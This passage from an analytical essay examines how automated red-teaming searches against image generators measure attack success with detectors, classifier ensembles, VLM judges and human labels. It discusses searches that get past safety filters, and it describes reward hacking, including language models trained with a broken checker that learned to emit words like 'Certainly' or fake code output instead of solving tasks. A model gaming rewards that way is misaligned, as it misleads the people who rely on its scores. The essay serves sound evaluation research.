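At e = 0.2, scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.8, 0.56 and 0.26. The gaps shrink to 60% of their former size, but the order stays the same, and a search that picks the highest expected score picks the same prompt as before. This holds for any flip rate below 50%, at which point every image has an expected score of 0.5. (It is the earlier formula for the expected attack success rate again, with a recall of 1 − e and a false positive rate of e.)

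The same formula may account for most of the fall in the reported rates. Mehrabi and colleagues do not state whether they counted successes before or after flipping the labels. If they counted afterwards, the success rate of a search that did exactly as well as before would appear to fall from 93.2% to 88.9%, 84.6% and 75.9%, close to what they reported. The results for the earlier sampling method also suggest that they counted afterwards, because its success rate rose as the labels got worse. Flips in the count pull every rate towards 50%, so they would raise a rate near 34%, whereas flips that only made the search harder would not be expected to raise it. The table corrects for flips in the count by subtracting e from each reported rate and dividing by 1 − 2e.

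| Labels flipped | Scoring rule, reported | Scoring rule, flips undone | Sampling method, reported | Sampling method, flips undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.0% | 93.3% | 36.7% | 35.2% |
| 10% | 87.9% | 97.4% | 36.9% | 33.6% |
| 20% | 77.6% | 96.0% | 40.5% | 34.2% |

On this reading the flips barely hurt the search, which is a stronger result than the paper claims. But small differences in the table don't mean much. The success rate of another *FLIRT* strategy went from 39.0% to 72.6% and back to 39.6% as the flip rate rose, so these searches vary a lot from run to run.

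#### How far the tolerance goes

The test was also easy because almost every image was already flagged. At a 20% flip rate, about 186 of 1,000 images would lose their flag and only 14 would gain one. On a well-defended product, most flips would instead flag harmless images. If 10 of 1,000 images are violations and the classifier is otherwise perfect, the flips remove the flag from 2 violations and add one to 198 harmless images. The flagged set then contains 198 harmless images and 8 violations, a ratio of about 25 to 1.

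Accuracy on average also helps only if the search averages scores. With the scores above and a 20% flip rate, a single comparison between an image that should score 1 and one that should score 0.1 puts them in the wrong order one time in five. Averaging scores over many images per prompt would fix this. *FLIRT* scores a prompt by one image and stores the result, so one mistakenly high score can keep a poor example on the list for a long time.

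Experiments on language models also find that random errors do limited damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) derive the same formula in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They also trained models to write code and deliberately corrupted the test results used as the reward. When they flipped the results for all of a model's attempts at a problem together, at rates up to 20%, average performance late in training stayed within one percentage point of performance with uncorrupted results, although a loss of about three points is within the uncertainty.

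Flipping the reward for each attempt separately did more damage. At a rate of 10%, one model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though this result comes from only two runs. A classifier that misjudges scattered images makes errors more like these. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of language models and faulty automatic rewards and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Exceptions include a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped.

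### Errors that do not average out

All of this concerns random error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is actually good or bad. An error is systematic if it depends on something else about the output, such as whether it contains a particular word.

Random and systematic errors can look the same in a standard accuracy test. Suppose one classifier flags one harmless picture in ten, whatever the picture contains, and another flags every picture of red paint but no other harmless ones. If a tenth of the harmless test images contain red paint, both classifiers have a false positive rate of 10%.

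Flipping labels at random preserves the classifier's ranking, including every place where the ranking is wrong. Suppose a real violation scores 0.9, a beach scene 0.3 and a wall splashed with red paint 0.95. Random flips at a rate of 20% change these scores to 0.74, 0.38 and 0.77 on average, so the wall still ranks highest. Averaging over a hundred pictures of painted walls only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. The prompt that produced the wall therefore stays on the list of prompts that the prompt writer imitates.

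The label-flipping experiment therefore does not test for systematic error. It treats the detectors' labels as correct, adds noise to them, and measures success with the same detectors. If all the images behind the 93.2% had been harmless pictures that NudeNet and Q16 consistently misclassified, the results would have been the same. Many of the detectors' known mistakes depend on image content. Q16, for example, flagged hundreds of ImageNet images because they showed gas masks or guillotines.

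Egashira and colleagues show how much the kind of error can matter. They trained two small language models to do arithmetic, using a checker they had broken in various ways. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly sound working, and their accuracy stalled. When it was "python", they learned to write something resembling computer code and made up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

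Training could collapse even when the checker made very few false positives at the start, because the model learned to produce outputs that caused more of them. A low average error rate measured before the search begins is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will stay reliable during the search.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. An image detector that misses one kind of violation would similarly steer the search toward other kinds. The search would report fewer kinds of harm, but the missed violations would not produce false discoveries.

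A defender of ready-made detectors can still argue that a systematic error does damage only if the prompt writer can exploit it. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey supports this. Faulty tests accepted some wrong programs, but the model never learned to produce more of them, and its accuracy on new problems didn't suffer. The argument is weaker for image generators, because they draw what the prompt names. If gas masks score highly, the prompt writer can exploit that just by mentioning one. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that widely used judges reward harmless borderline images on well-defended products.

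### Replacing the classifiers with people

Mehrabi and colleagues also note that every component of *FLIRT* is replaceable, so anyone who distrusts the detectors could have people score the images instead. They preferred classifiers because showing people unsafe images causes its own problems.

The scoring rule would work just as well with human scores, but using them would give up most of the advantages of ready-made detectors. At a content moderator's pace, a person would need about three to eight hours to score one run of 1,000 images, and 250 to 750 hours to score the roughly 90,000 images in the paper's main comparison.

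People could also step in only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching between the broken checker and a correct one. When they used the correct checker at every tenth step, runs that would have stalled were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the correct checker at every second step, and in most cases the models still produced the trigger, now alongside sound reasoning. An image search may behave differently, since *FLIRT* changes only the examples and not the model that writes the prompts.

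An easier option is to keep using the detectors to guide the search and have people check a random sample of the flagged images. One person could check a hundred images in less than an hour. This wouldn't stop the search from drifting, but it would show whether most of the successes were gore or red paint.

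## The case for combining several detectors

Checking a random sample of flagged images reveals drift only after it has happened. Some researchers try to prevent it by scoring every image with several detectors. Each detector has its own blind spots, so a harmless image that one detector wrongly flags receives little reward if the others score it correctly. The search has to find images that most of the detectors flag, which should be easier with a real violation than with a painted wall. How well this works depends on the rule for combining the scores and on how often the detectors are wrong about the same images.

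### What each rule does to the errors

The any-flag rule counts an image as harmful if at least one detector flags it. The majority rule requires more than half of the detectors to flag it. Averaging compares the mean of the detectors' scores with a threshold.

Suppose three detectors give an image of a painted wall scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The any-flag rule counts the image as harmful, but the majority rule and averaging don't, since only one detector flagged it and the mean is 0.4. Averaging and majority can also disagree. If the scores are 0.7, 0.45 and 0.45, averaging flags the image because the mean is 0.53, but the majority rule doesn't because only one score is above the threshold. Averaging suits a search because it gives a graded reward. *FLIRT* adds two scores together, which ranks prompts in the same order as averaging because the sum is twice the average.

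Now suppose that each of the three detectors wrongly flags 10% of harmless images, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one flags a given harmless image is

$$1-0.9^3=27.1\%$$

and the chance that at least two do is

$$3\cdot 0.1^2\cdot 0.9+0.1^3=2.8\%$$

where the 3 counts the possible pairs of mistaken detectors. The table adds recall, assuming that each detector flags 70% of violations, and precision at a base rate of 10%.

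| Rule, with independent errors | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 70% | 44% |
| Any of three | 27.1% | 97.3% | 29% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 78.4% | 76% |
| All three | 0.1% | 34.3% | 97% |

The majority rule beats a single detector on every measure when the detectors' errors are independent. If all three detectors always make the same mistakes, every rule gives the same results as a single detector, shown in the first row.

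Drawing several images per prompt raises the error rates again. If a prompt counts as a success when any of its three images is flagged, a harmless prompt has nine chances to succeed by mistake under the any-flag rule, one for each detector on each image. If errors are independent, 61% of harmless prompts would succeed, compared with 8% under the majority rule. Images from the same prompt resemble each other, so the real figures would probably be lower.

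Voting also helps only when the detectors are right more often than not. Judging by Kharlapenko and colleagues' figures, Q16 flagged about three quarters of the harmless images when tested for graphic violence on DALL·E 3 output. A majority vote of three independent detectors with that error rate would wrongly flag 84% of harmless images, more than one such detector would alone.

### How independent the errors are

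Q16, LAION's detector, Stable Diffusion's filter and the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier all rely on CLIP, so their errors are probably correlated. NudeNet doesn't use CLIP, but it detects only nudity.

Combining detectors helps much less when their errors partly overlap. Suppose the three detectors from the table always agree on half of all images and make independent errors on the other half. The majority rule then wrongly flags 6.4% of harmless images instead of 2.8%.

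The 6.4% figure may be too optimistic for a search, because it applies to images drawn at random. A search favors prompts whose images score highly, and the harmless images that score highly are those that several detectors wrongly flag at once. Adding detectors makes such images rarer and harder to find, which helps if the search is short. A long search has more time to find them, and because the detectors agree on these images, their high average score is wrongly taken as strong evidence of harm.

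Covering more harms also conflicts with requiring detectors to agree. A search that pairs NudeNet with Q16 to cover both nudity and violence has to count an image as unsafe if either detector flags it, which raises the false positive rate. Majority voting only makes sense among detectors of the same harm, and few detectors exist for hateful symbols or self-harm.

### How three searches combine their detectors

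*ART* uses the any-flag rule to choose its training data. It collects prompts and pictures from a public gallery by searching for 81 keywords, then runs three text detectors on the prompts and three image detectors (Q16 and two not-safe-for-work detectors) on the pictures. It keeps a prompt and its picture if no text detector flags the prompt and at least one image detector flags the picture.

The result was 15,607 pairs in seven categories, and only 1,075 of the pairs were sexual. The rule was strict about prompts but lenient about pictures, since a false alarm from one image detector was enough to present a harmless picture to the models as unsafe. When *ART* ran, its detectors scored the images only after the last round. The success rates on three downloadable image generators were 56% to 63%.

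*ART* notes that others can easily add or replace detectors. Under the any-flag rule, however, each added detector reduces precision. Five independent detectors, each with a 10% false positive rate, would together flag 41% of harmless images.

*GenBreak* (2025) uses averaging, with the stated aim of preventing reward hacking. It trains a language model to write prompts by reinforcement learning, and the part of the reward that measures harm is

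$$R_{\text{tox}}(y)=\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{k\in S_c}M_k(y)$$

Here y is the image, c is the category of harm, S_c is the set of classifiers that apply to that category, and M_k(y) is the score from classifier k. For nudity, the set is NudeNet, the sexual head of the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier, and LlavaGuard. NudeNet's score is its highest confidence in any of four exposed body parts, which don't include feet or bellies. NudeNet doesn't apply to violence and hate, so those categories have only two classifiers.

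For violence and hate, LlavaGuard alone determines which images count as successes. *GenBreak* counts an image as harmful if the average of the two classifiers' scores exceeds 0.5, and LlavaGuard gives only 0 or 1. If the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier gives an image 0.99 for violence but LlavaGuard gives it 0, the average is 0.495 and the image doesn't count. If LlavaGuard gives 1 and the other classifier gives only 0.02, the average is 0.51 and the image counts. The Multi-Headed Safety Classifier still affects the search, since a higher score from it raises the reward.

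For nudity, the average behaves more like a majority vote. The other two detectors' scores must add up to more than 1.5 if LlavaGuard outputs 0, but only to more than 0.5 if it outputs 1.

*GenBreak* (2026), the version that appeared in June at the computer-vision conference CVPR, generated 5,000 test prompts per category for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. It counted a prompt as successful if the prompt and its image passed a set of safety filters and the image's average score exceeded 0.5. The success rates were 80.7% for nudity, 89.5% for violence and 95.0% for hate. These figures can't show whether averaging prevented reward hacking, because they rely on the same average that served as the reward.

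One of the filters was Stable Diffusion's own, which screens for sexual content. A search for nudity therefore succeeds only when an image passes this filter but the classifiers' average score rates it as harmful. Such an image may show nudity that the filter missed, which is what the search is meant to find, or it may be a harmless picture that the classifiers scored too high.

A high average score can reveal little. In the same comparison, a simpler reinforcement-learning method averaged 0.997 for violence with prompts that were nearly all alike. If both classifiers had misclassified the kind of picture those prompts produced, the score would have been just as high.

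*GenBreak* includes one check with a classifier not used in training. Grok 4 Fast, a vision-language model from xAI, scored nudity in images from two commercial generators, and *GenBreak* still did better than rival methods. This is evidence that its lead does not come only from quirks of the three training classifiers.

It is weaker evidence that the images were violations, because a suggestive picture without exposed genitals or female breasts can score 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5. Grok is instructed to reserve scores of 0.7 and above for such exposure and more explicit content.

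FGPI, which Xu, Chen and colleagues published in 2025, combines an ensemble of detectors with feedback from a vision-language model. The detectors label the picture safe or unsafe. The vision-language model receives the picture, with that label as part of its instructions, then explains how well the picture matches the intended harm and proposes a new prompt. Its assessment isn't independent of the detectors because it is given their label, though in principle a model that can describe the picture could identify the "blood" as paint. FGPI's reported success rate on DALL·E 3 was 85.71%.

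### Three evaluators for the same search

Researchers can also use several classifiers without merging them, by reporting a separate success rate for each. Ma and colleagues do this for their system, ADVPIE, and for three rival methods. A prompt succeeds if it passes a text filter and the classifier flags at least one of its three images. For *FLIRT* on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the success rate is 50.06% with Gemma 3, 43.36% with LlavaGuard and 1.31% with Google's SafeSearch.

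Given these three rates, the overall success rate depends heavily on how the evaluators' flags are combined. At least 50.06% of prompts would succeed if one flag were enough, and at most 1.31% if all three evaluators had to agree. If a majority were required, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 45%, depending on how often Gemma 3 and LlavaGuard flag the same prompts.

Some of the spread comes from the categories tested. Ma and colleagues test 11, whereas SafeSearch mainly covers adult content and violence. Four of the 11 (spam, political content, public health and deception) account for just over half of the successes Gemma 3 counted for *FLIRT* on a safety-trained variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. *FLIRT*'s success rate on that model was 64.7% for spam but 2.2% for violence. SafeSearch is unlikely to flag a picture of a pop-up advertisement, and many image generators' rules wouldn't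 prohibit one either.

But the gap remains when only sexual content counts. ADVPIE's success rate in that category, on a safety-trained variant of Stable Diffusion 2.1, was 37.7% when judged by Gemma 3, 36.7% by LlavaGuard and 3.5% by SafeSearch. Ma and colleagues say that SafeSearch applies conservative detection logic, which would have the same effect as a high threshold. Their definition of sexual content is broad and includes suggestive poses. SafeSearch may be missing violations, or the other two may be flagging pictures that most people would allow, and we can't tell which from the three rates alone.

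The verdicts of Ma and colleagues' three human annotators show the effect of the combination rules too.

| Search and target | Gemma 3 | LlavaGuard | SafeSearch | At least one person | Majority of people | All three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FLIRT*, FLUX | 49.3% | 40.5% | 0.9% | 30.5% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| ADVPIE, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% | 36.5% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
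| ADVPIE, safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |

The human majority again lies between SafeSearch and the other two evaluators. The annotators also disagreed a lot among themselves. If each annotator gave one overall verdict per pair, the figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large imply a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.2.

More worryingly, two classifiers can agree on a large difference between targets that people don't see. Gemma 3 and LlavaGuard both rate Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as nearly twice as vulnerable to ADVPIE as the safety-trained model, but the human majority found slightly more successes on the safety-trained model. The human samples are small, so the difference between 12% and 15% means little.

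Using different models to guide a search and to count its successes is meant to expose this kind of problem. ADVPIE does this only partly, because Gemma 3 guides the search and is also one of the two evaluators. If the search had exploited errors peculiar to Gemma 3, ADVPIE's success rate should fall unusually far when LlavaGuard is the evaluator instead. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large it falls by 21%, about the same as for Groot (20%) and *ART* (24%), which Gemma 3 did not guide. So there is no sign that ADVPIE exploited Gemma 3 in particular. However, both evaluators give success rates far above the human majority's, so they may share many errors.

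The comparison between methods is more reliable than the estimated failure rates. ADVPIE ranks first under all three evaluators on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX, and first by human majority on all four targets. Several imperfect evaluators can therefore help a researcher learn which search works best, provided they are not used to estimate how often the product fails.

### How accurate combinations have been

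Kharlapenko and colleagues had no usable code for FGPI, so they rebuilt its ensemble from the published description and tested it against human labels. Their version may differ from the original. The test used 433 DALL·E 3 images from searches for hate, self-injury, suicide and graphic violence, and people had labeled 88 of the images as explicit violations.

The ensemble's precision was 0.24 and its recall 0.66. It correctly flagged about 58 violations and wrongly flagged about 184 harmless images, a false positive rate of about 53%. For graphic violence, it found 24 of the 25 violations but flagged about 100 of the 130 images.

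Its F1 was 0.35, the same as for Q16 alone. Flagging all 433 images would have scored 0.34. One not-safe-for-work detector from *ART*'s suite flagged practically all of them, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision equal to the base rate. Under the any-flag rule, a single detector like this makes the combination flag practically everything, regardless of the other detectors' outputs.

The test is harsh for two reasons. The images came from red-teaming searches, so many were borderline, and the annotators counted borderline images as harmless. Agreement among the annotators was also low (kappa = 0.34), so some of the ensemble's apparent mistakes are debatable. But a reward has to work on the borderline images that searches produce, so this test is more relevant than one on clear-cut photographs.

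For nudity, the same researchers report separate results for three detectors, which makes it possible to put limits on how well a majority vote could do. On images from Leonardo.ai, a fairly permissive commercial generator, NudeNet flagged 55% of the violations, LAION's detector 95% and Stable Diffusion's filter 73%. A majority vote would have caught at least 60% of the violations no matter how the detectors' misses overlapped, so it would have been usable there.

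On DALL·E 3, the three detectors flagged only about 4, 6 and 6 of 53 violations. The any-flag rule could have found at most 16 of them. A majority vote could have found at most 8, so a search that used that vote as its reward would get no credit for at least 45. DALL·E 3's own safeguards may already have blocked the images that these detectors would have recognized.

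## The case for a judge checked against human labels

A vote can't catch violations that almost none of the voters detect. Kharlapenko and colleagues instead use a single strong vision-language model. They write a strict criterion for each harm, have the model score every image against it, measure how often the model is wrong, and choose the threshold by comparing its scores with human labels. Their main results count only successes that people have confirmed.

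The researchers work for White Circle, a Paris startup. Its software checks the inputs and outputs of a company's AI models against that company's own policies, according to Nolan (2026), in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*. White Circle also offers automated testing of AI systems. It therefore gains commercially when a test shows that a product's built-in safeguards fail, so it matters who labeled the images and how.

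### From a policy to a frozen criterion

Kharlapenko and colleagues first turn the definition of a harm in the target's own policy into strict success criteria. They found that classifiers given a vague criterion such as "unsafe content" either miss violations or reward harmless borderline images. They then run small trial searches on a test system that combines the downloadable generator FLUX.2 with OpenAI's moderation service. They inspect the false positives and the cases of reward hacking, then revise the criteria.

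In a hypothetical example, the first criterion for graphic violence is "visible blood on a person", and the trial search returns images of house painters covered in red paint. The researchers add that a wound must be visible. The next trial might return actors in zombie makeup, and the researchers would have to decide whether those images count.

The revisions also set the scores for near misses. If an open wound scored 1 and everything else scored 0, almost every image from a well-defended product would score 0, and the scores would not show which prompts had come close. Giving 0.5 to blood without a wound lets the prompt writer improve step by step, but an image counts as a success only at 0.7 or above.

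The researchers freeze the criteria before running the comparisons they report, so that they can't keep adjusting the wording until their own method looks best. They did, however, make minor adjustments for some of the stronger targets. They plan to publish the criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury but will withhold those for hate and suicide, which they consider easier to misuse. Outsiders won't be able to check how well those two match any company's policy.

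The judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It receives the criterion, the image and an instruction to be strict, and returns a score from 0 to 1 with a brief reason.

### The human labels

Annotators labeled about 1,300 images from different targets, harms and stages of the search. They marked each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only the last counts as a violation. For most of the sets, three or four people labeled each image independently.

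All the annotators came from the author team, so they had a stake in the results. Counting borderline images as harmless works against that interest because it lowers their own method's success rate. The annotators also had no detailed rubric or examples, while the judge had a carefully revised criterion. When the two disagree, the judge may have misread the image, or the annotator may have applied a different standard of harm.

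For nudity, the researchers deliberately labeled more images that Gemini scored highly, which makes the judge's recall look higher than it would be on everything the search produces. Suppose a search produces 1,000 images. The judge flags 50, of which 30 are violations, and misses another 19 among the remaining 950. Its recall is 30 of 49, or 61%. If people label all 50 flagged images but only a tenth of the others, they will find about 2 of the 19 misses, and recall will appear to be 30 of 32, or 94%. Precision doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the flagged images.

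### Why 0.7

The researchers tested several thresholds on 582 labeled images of sexual content, 216 of them violations. The last column covers only the 177 images from DALL·E 3.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Recall on DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

A threshold of 0.8 would find only about 5 of 53 violations on DALL·E 3, although 95% of the images it flags are violations. A threshold of 0.7 gives the search many more successes to work with, but people have to remove the false positives afterwards. The case for 0.7 over 0.6 is weaker, because F1 is 0.77 at both.

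If the researchers chose the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same labels, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high. The effect is probably small because they use one threshold for every harm and target.

### How accurate the judge is

The next table shows the judge's accuracy on nudity at 0.7, measured on a slightly different set of images. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

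| Target | Violations / images | Precision | Recall | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 137 / 258 | 0.87 | 0.76 | About 13% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 / 64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | About 16% |
| DALL·E 3 | 53 / 189 | 0.67 | 0.70 | About 13% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 / 87 | 0.56 | 0.91 | About 25% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 / 164 | 0.51 | 0.73 | About 13% |

The judge's precision falls from 0.87 on Leonardo.ai to 0.51 on Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's image generators, because 53% of the Leonardo.ai images were harmful, compared with 16% of the Nano Banana Pro ones. The judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless images from both. Precision measured on one target therefore can't be applied to another, even if the judge behaves the same way on both.

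The judge is a Google model, but the human labels give no sign that it was lenient on nudity in images from Google's generators. Its recall for nudity was highest on one of them, Nano Banana 2. Denis Shilov, White Circle's founder, questioned a similar arrangement at another company when he asked Nolan, "Why would you trust Anthropic to judge Anthropic's model outputs?"

The judge does worse on the 433 DALL·E 3 images from searches for other harms. Its precision was 0.49, so about half of the images it flagged were not explicit violations. Its recall was 0.69 overall but only 0.37 for suicide. Its overall F1 of 0.57 is still well above the 0.35 that the rebuilt FGPI ensemble reached on the same images.

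### What people still remove

A judge with these error rates overstates success, so Kharlapenko and colleagues have people check the nudity results. The table's first two columns of figures count prompts. A prompt succeeds by the judge's count if any of its three images scores at least 0.7, and by the human count if people confirm an explicit violation. All the rates come from the last stage of the search, which reuses the best approaches from the first stage.

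| Target | Success by judge | Confirmed by people | Judge's rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% | 16.4% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% | 8.8% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% | 3.4% |

Human review removed 45% of the apparent successes on DALL·E 3, even though the judge had already been calibrated on that model. In the first stage, it removed more than half, lowering the success rate from 11.84% to 5.16%.

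For the other harms, the judge flagged too many images for people to review them all. The researchers instead report a precision-adjusted ASR, which is the judge's success rate multiplied by its precision on a labeled sample for that harm and target. For hate on DALL·E 3, the calculation is

$$69.9\%\times 0.47=32.9\%$$

The last column of the table applies the same method to nudity, for which a human-confirmed rate is available. The estimates are close to that rate for Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, though this is weaker evidence for the method if the labeled samples came from the same runs. For DALL·E 3 the estimate is three percentage points too high. Part of the mismatch may arise because precision is calculated per image and the success rate per prompt.

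Adjusting the judge's rates for its precision can change which harm looks like the bigger problem. On Nano Banana 2, the unadjusted rate was higher for graphic violence (54.9%) than for self-injury (50.5%). The judge's precision was 0.38 for violence and 0.93 for self-injury, so the adjusted rates are 20.9% and 47.0%.

Some of the adjusted rates depend on very few labels. For hate and suicide on the two newer products, one person labeled 30 images from each run that had scored 0.7 or more. For hate on GPT-Image-2, precision was 0.60 (18 of 30). A standard 95% confidence interval for that precision is about 0.42 to 0.75, so the adjusted rate of 31.0% could be from about 22% to 39%, before allowing for any bias in one person's labels.

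Neither method counts the violations that the judge missed. In the invented example from the first section, the classifier's ASR was 16% and its precision was 7 in 16, which gives an adjusted rate of 7%. The true rate was 10%, but the classifier missed 3 of the 10 violations. In general, the adjusted rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall. Dividing by recall corrects it only if the recall estimate is reliable, and labeling mostly high-scoring images inflates that estimate. Human review of flagged images also omits missed violations, so the confirmed rates are best read as minimums for the prompts tested.

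### Choosing a model that will do the job

A strong model may be unusable as a judge if it refuses to score many of the images. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried other models on the 582 images of sexual content, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 242. (For each model, the published counts add up to slightly more than 582.) The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored all but one image and reached an F1 of 0.78, slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

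A judge's refusals do more damage than losing the same number of images at random, because a model is probably most likely to refuse the most explicit ones. Scoring a refusal as 0 teaches the search to avoid the worst violations, while scoring it as 1 rewards anything that makes the judge refuse. If the refused images are left out, the accuracy figures describe only the milder ones.

Every judge also needs its own threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer and more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but at a threshold of 0.7 it found only 30% of the violations, against 84% for the older model. At 0.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 70%. Switching to a newer judge without changing the threshold could therefore sharply lower the reported success rate even if the image generator stayed the same. Fresh human labels would reveal the cause, but the team would have to collect them each time a company retires the model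 used as the judge.

Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. When Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V with three wordings, its F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71, so they queried the model with all three and took a majority vote. The vote scored 0.71, no better than the best single wording, but with it researchers don't have to know in advance which wording is best. Voting also triples the cost and the time. Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V took about $20 and 50 minutes at the time. At those rates, judging the 4,000 images in the two stages of the White Circle search would take more than three hours with one wording and ten with three.

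A judge may also have quirks that no other model shares, so Kharlapenko and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with six other models on the 582 images. At a threshold of 0.7, the others agreed with it on 75% to 84% of images, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Two such judges would agree on about half of the images by chance, so these agreement rates correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, similar to or somewhat above the agreement among the human annotators on nudity. This suggests that different models apply the nudity criterion in much the same way, though they could all share some errors.

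### Judging from written rules without labels

Human labels are the expensive part of this approach, and a policy change can make them obsolete. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to do without them by making the rules precise enough for a model to apply directly.

The method begins with a language model that rates each rule for objectivity out of 10 and rewrites it until it scores at least 9. One rule prohibited people in swimwear or underwear from having their legs apart "in a suggestive way", and the rewritten rule specifies an angle of more than 90 degrees. On 100 test images per rule, accuracy rose from 74% to 98%. However, each version had its own test images, so some of the gain may come from easier images.

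A language model first splits each rule into simple conditions. To save time, CLIP compares the image with every rule and discards those that seem irrelevant, which removes 67% of the rules but keeps 96.6% of the ones an image violates. The judge then checks the remaining rules one at a time. For a rule against fatal injuries, it checks whether people or animals are visible, whether they have bloody injuries, and whether those injuries seem likely to cause imminent death. The image violates the rule only if every condition holds. In several examples, GPT-4o misjudged a complex rule as a whole but answered the question about its condition correctly.

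For each condition, the judge answers yes or no, and the score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two:

$$M(x,c)=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

Models lean toward one answer on some questions before seeing any image, so a fixed cutoff of 0.5 on the probability of "yes" can misjudge images. When asked about fatal injuries, one model gave "yes" a probability below 0.5 even for many images that showed them. Wang and colleagues therefore ask the same question without the image and use the resulting probability, M₀, as a baseline. They treat the condition in the question as unmet if the probability with the image is below 0.7M₀, and as met if it is above 0.8 + 0.2M₀.

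Suppose the baseline, the model's probability of a yes without the picture, is 0.2. A score below 0.14 then means no, and a score above 0.84 means yes. A score of 0.4 goes to a slower step, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. A cutoff of 0.5 would count that score as a no, even though seeing the picture doubled the probability of a yes. The judge can also compare its score with the score for the same picture with the central object removed. If the score barely changes, the model may have been reacting to the background, such as blood on the ground near an unhurt animal. Without these corrections, the accuracy of one small model fell from 87.4% to 66.6%.

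With a larger open model, InternVL2-76B, the full method reached an F1 of 0.949 on about 1,400 generated images. The same model scored 0.846 when given all the rules at once and asked for a yes or no, and 0.691 when asked only whether the image was inappropriate for public viewing.

These scores are much higher than those of White Circle's judge, but the tests are very different. Wang and colleagues made their test images from prompts that described either a violation or a near miss, and removed images that didn't match. Half of the images were violations. The method's recall and accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless images. If only 5% of images were violations, as might happen on a well-defended product, only about 44% of the images it flagged would be violations.

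A precise rule can also be a poor description of harm. One of the rewritten rules prohibits any image of a person taking a shower or bath, which would include a shampoo advertisement showing someone in the shower. The 90-degree rule could prohibit a picture of a swimmer doing breaststroke. A judge could apply both rules perfectly and still reward a search for finding pictures that most people would allow. Comparing the judge's verdicts with labels from people who haven't seen the rules would reveal this, so written rules reduce the need for human labels but don't remove it.

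### What the developers of image generators report

OpenAI also uses an automated judge to test its image generators. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce violations. A grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI's filters would have stopped 658 of those and missed the other 27. The company therefore reports safe output for 99.1% of the images.

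Ten judgments per image reduce random variation but not consistent errors, such as mistaking paint for blood. The card includes no comparison of the grader with human labels, so the grader's precision and recall are unknown. Any violation the grader missed counts as a safe output. If it missed one violation in ten and made no other mistakes, the images it passed would include another 76 violations. If the filters missed them too, 103 violations would have reached users instead of 27, and the safe share would be 96.7%.

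People had a larger role where judging the harm required expert knowledge. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert found a few that were accurate enough that they could possibly help, and the company tightened its safeguards. It also tested its safety monitor on 772 such images, but reported only that precision and recall were comparable to those of its text-based systems.

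OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that its automated labels may contain errors. The share of test prompts that led to an undetected violation was 1.09% for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models, and 1.64% for Images 2.0. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and the significance test doesn't account for labeling errors.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, reports that specialist teams red-teamed the product by hand and that evaluators from outside the development team assessed it separately. Google also uses automated evaluations, which it says it is refining to reduce false positives and false negatives. The card gives no error rates for these and no safety results for the image generator.

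## The case for keeping people as the measure of harm

Calibrating a judge against human labels assumes that people broadly agree on what the labels should be. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye and colleagues question that assumption, arguing that people's values and experiences shape what they consider safe, so no single definition of safety can hold for everyone. They would rather record several perspectives than combine ratings into one safe-or-unsafe label. They also use automation to extend human creativity rather than replace it.

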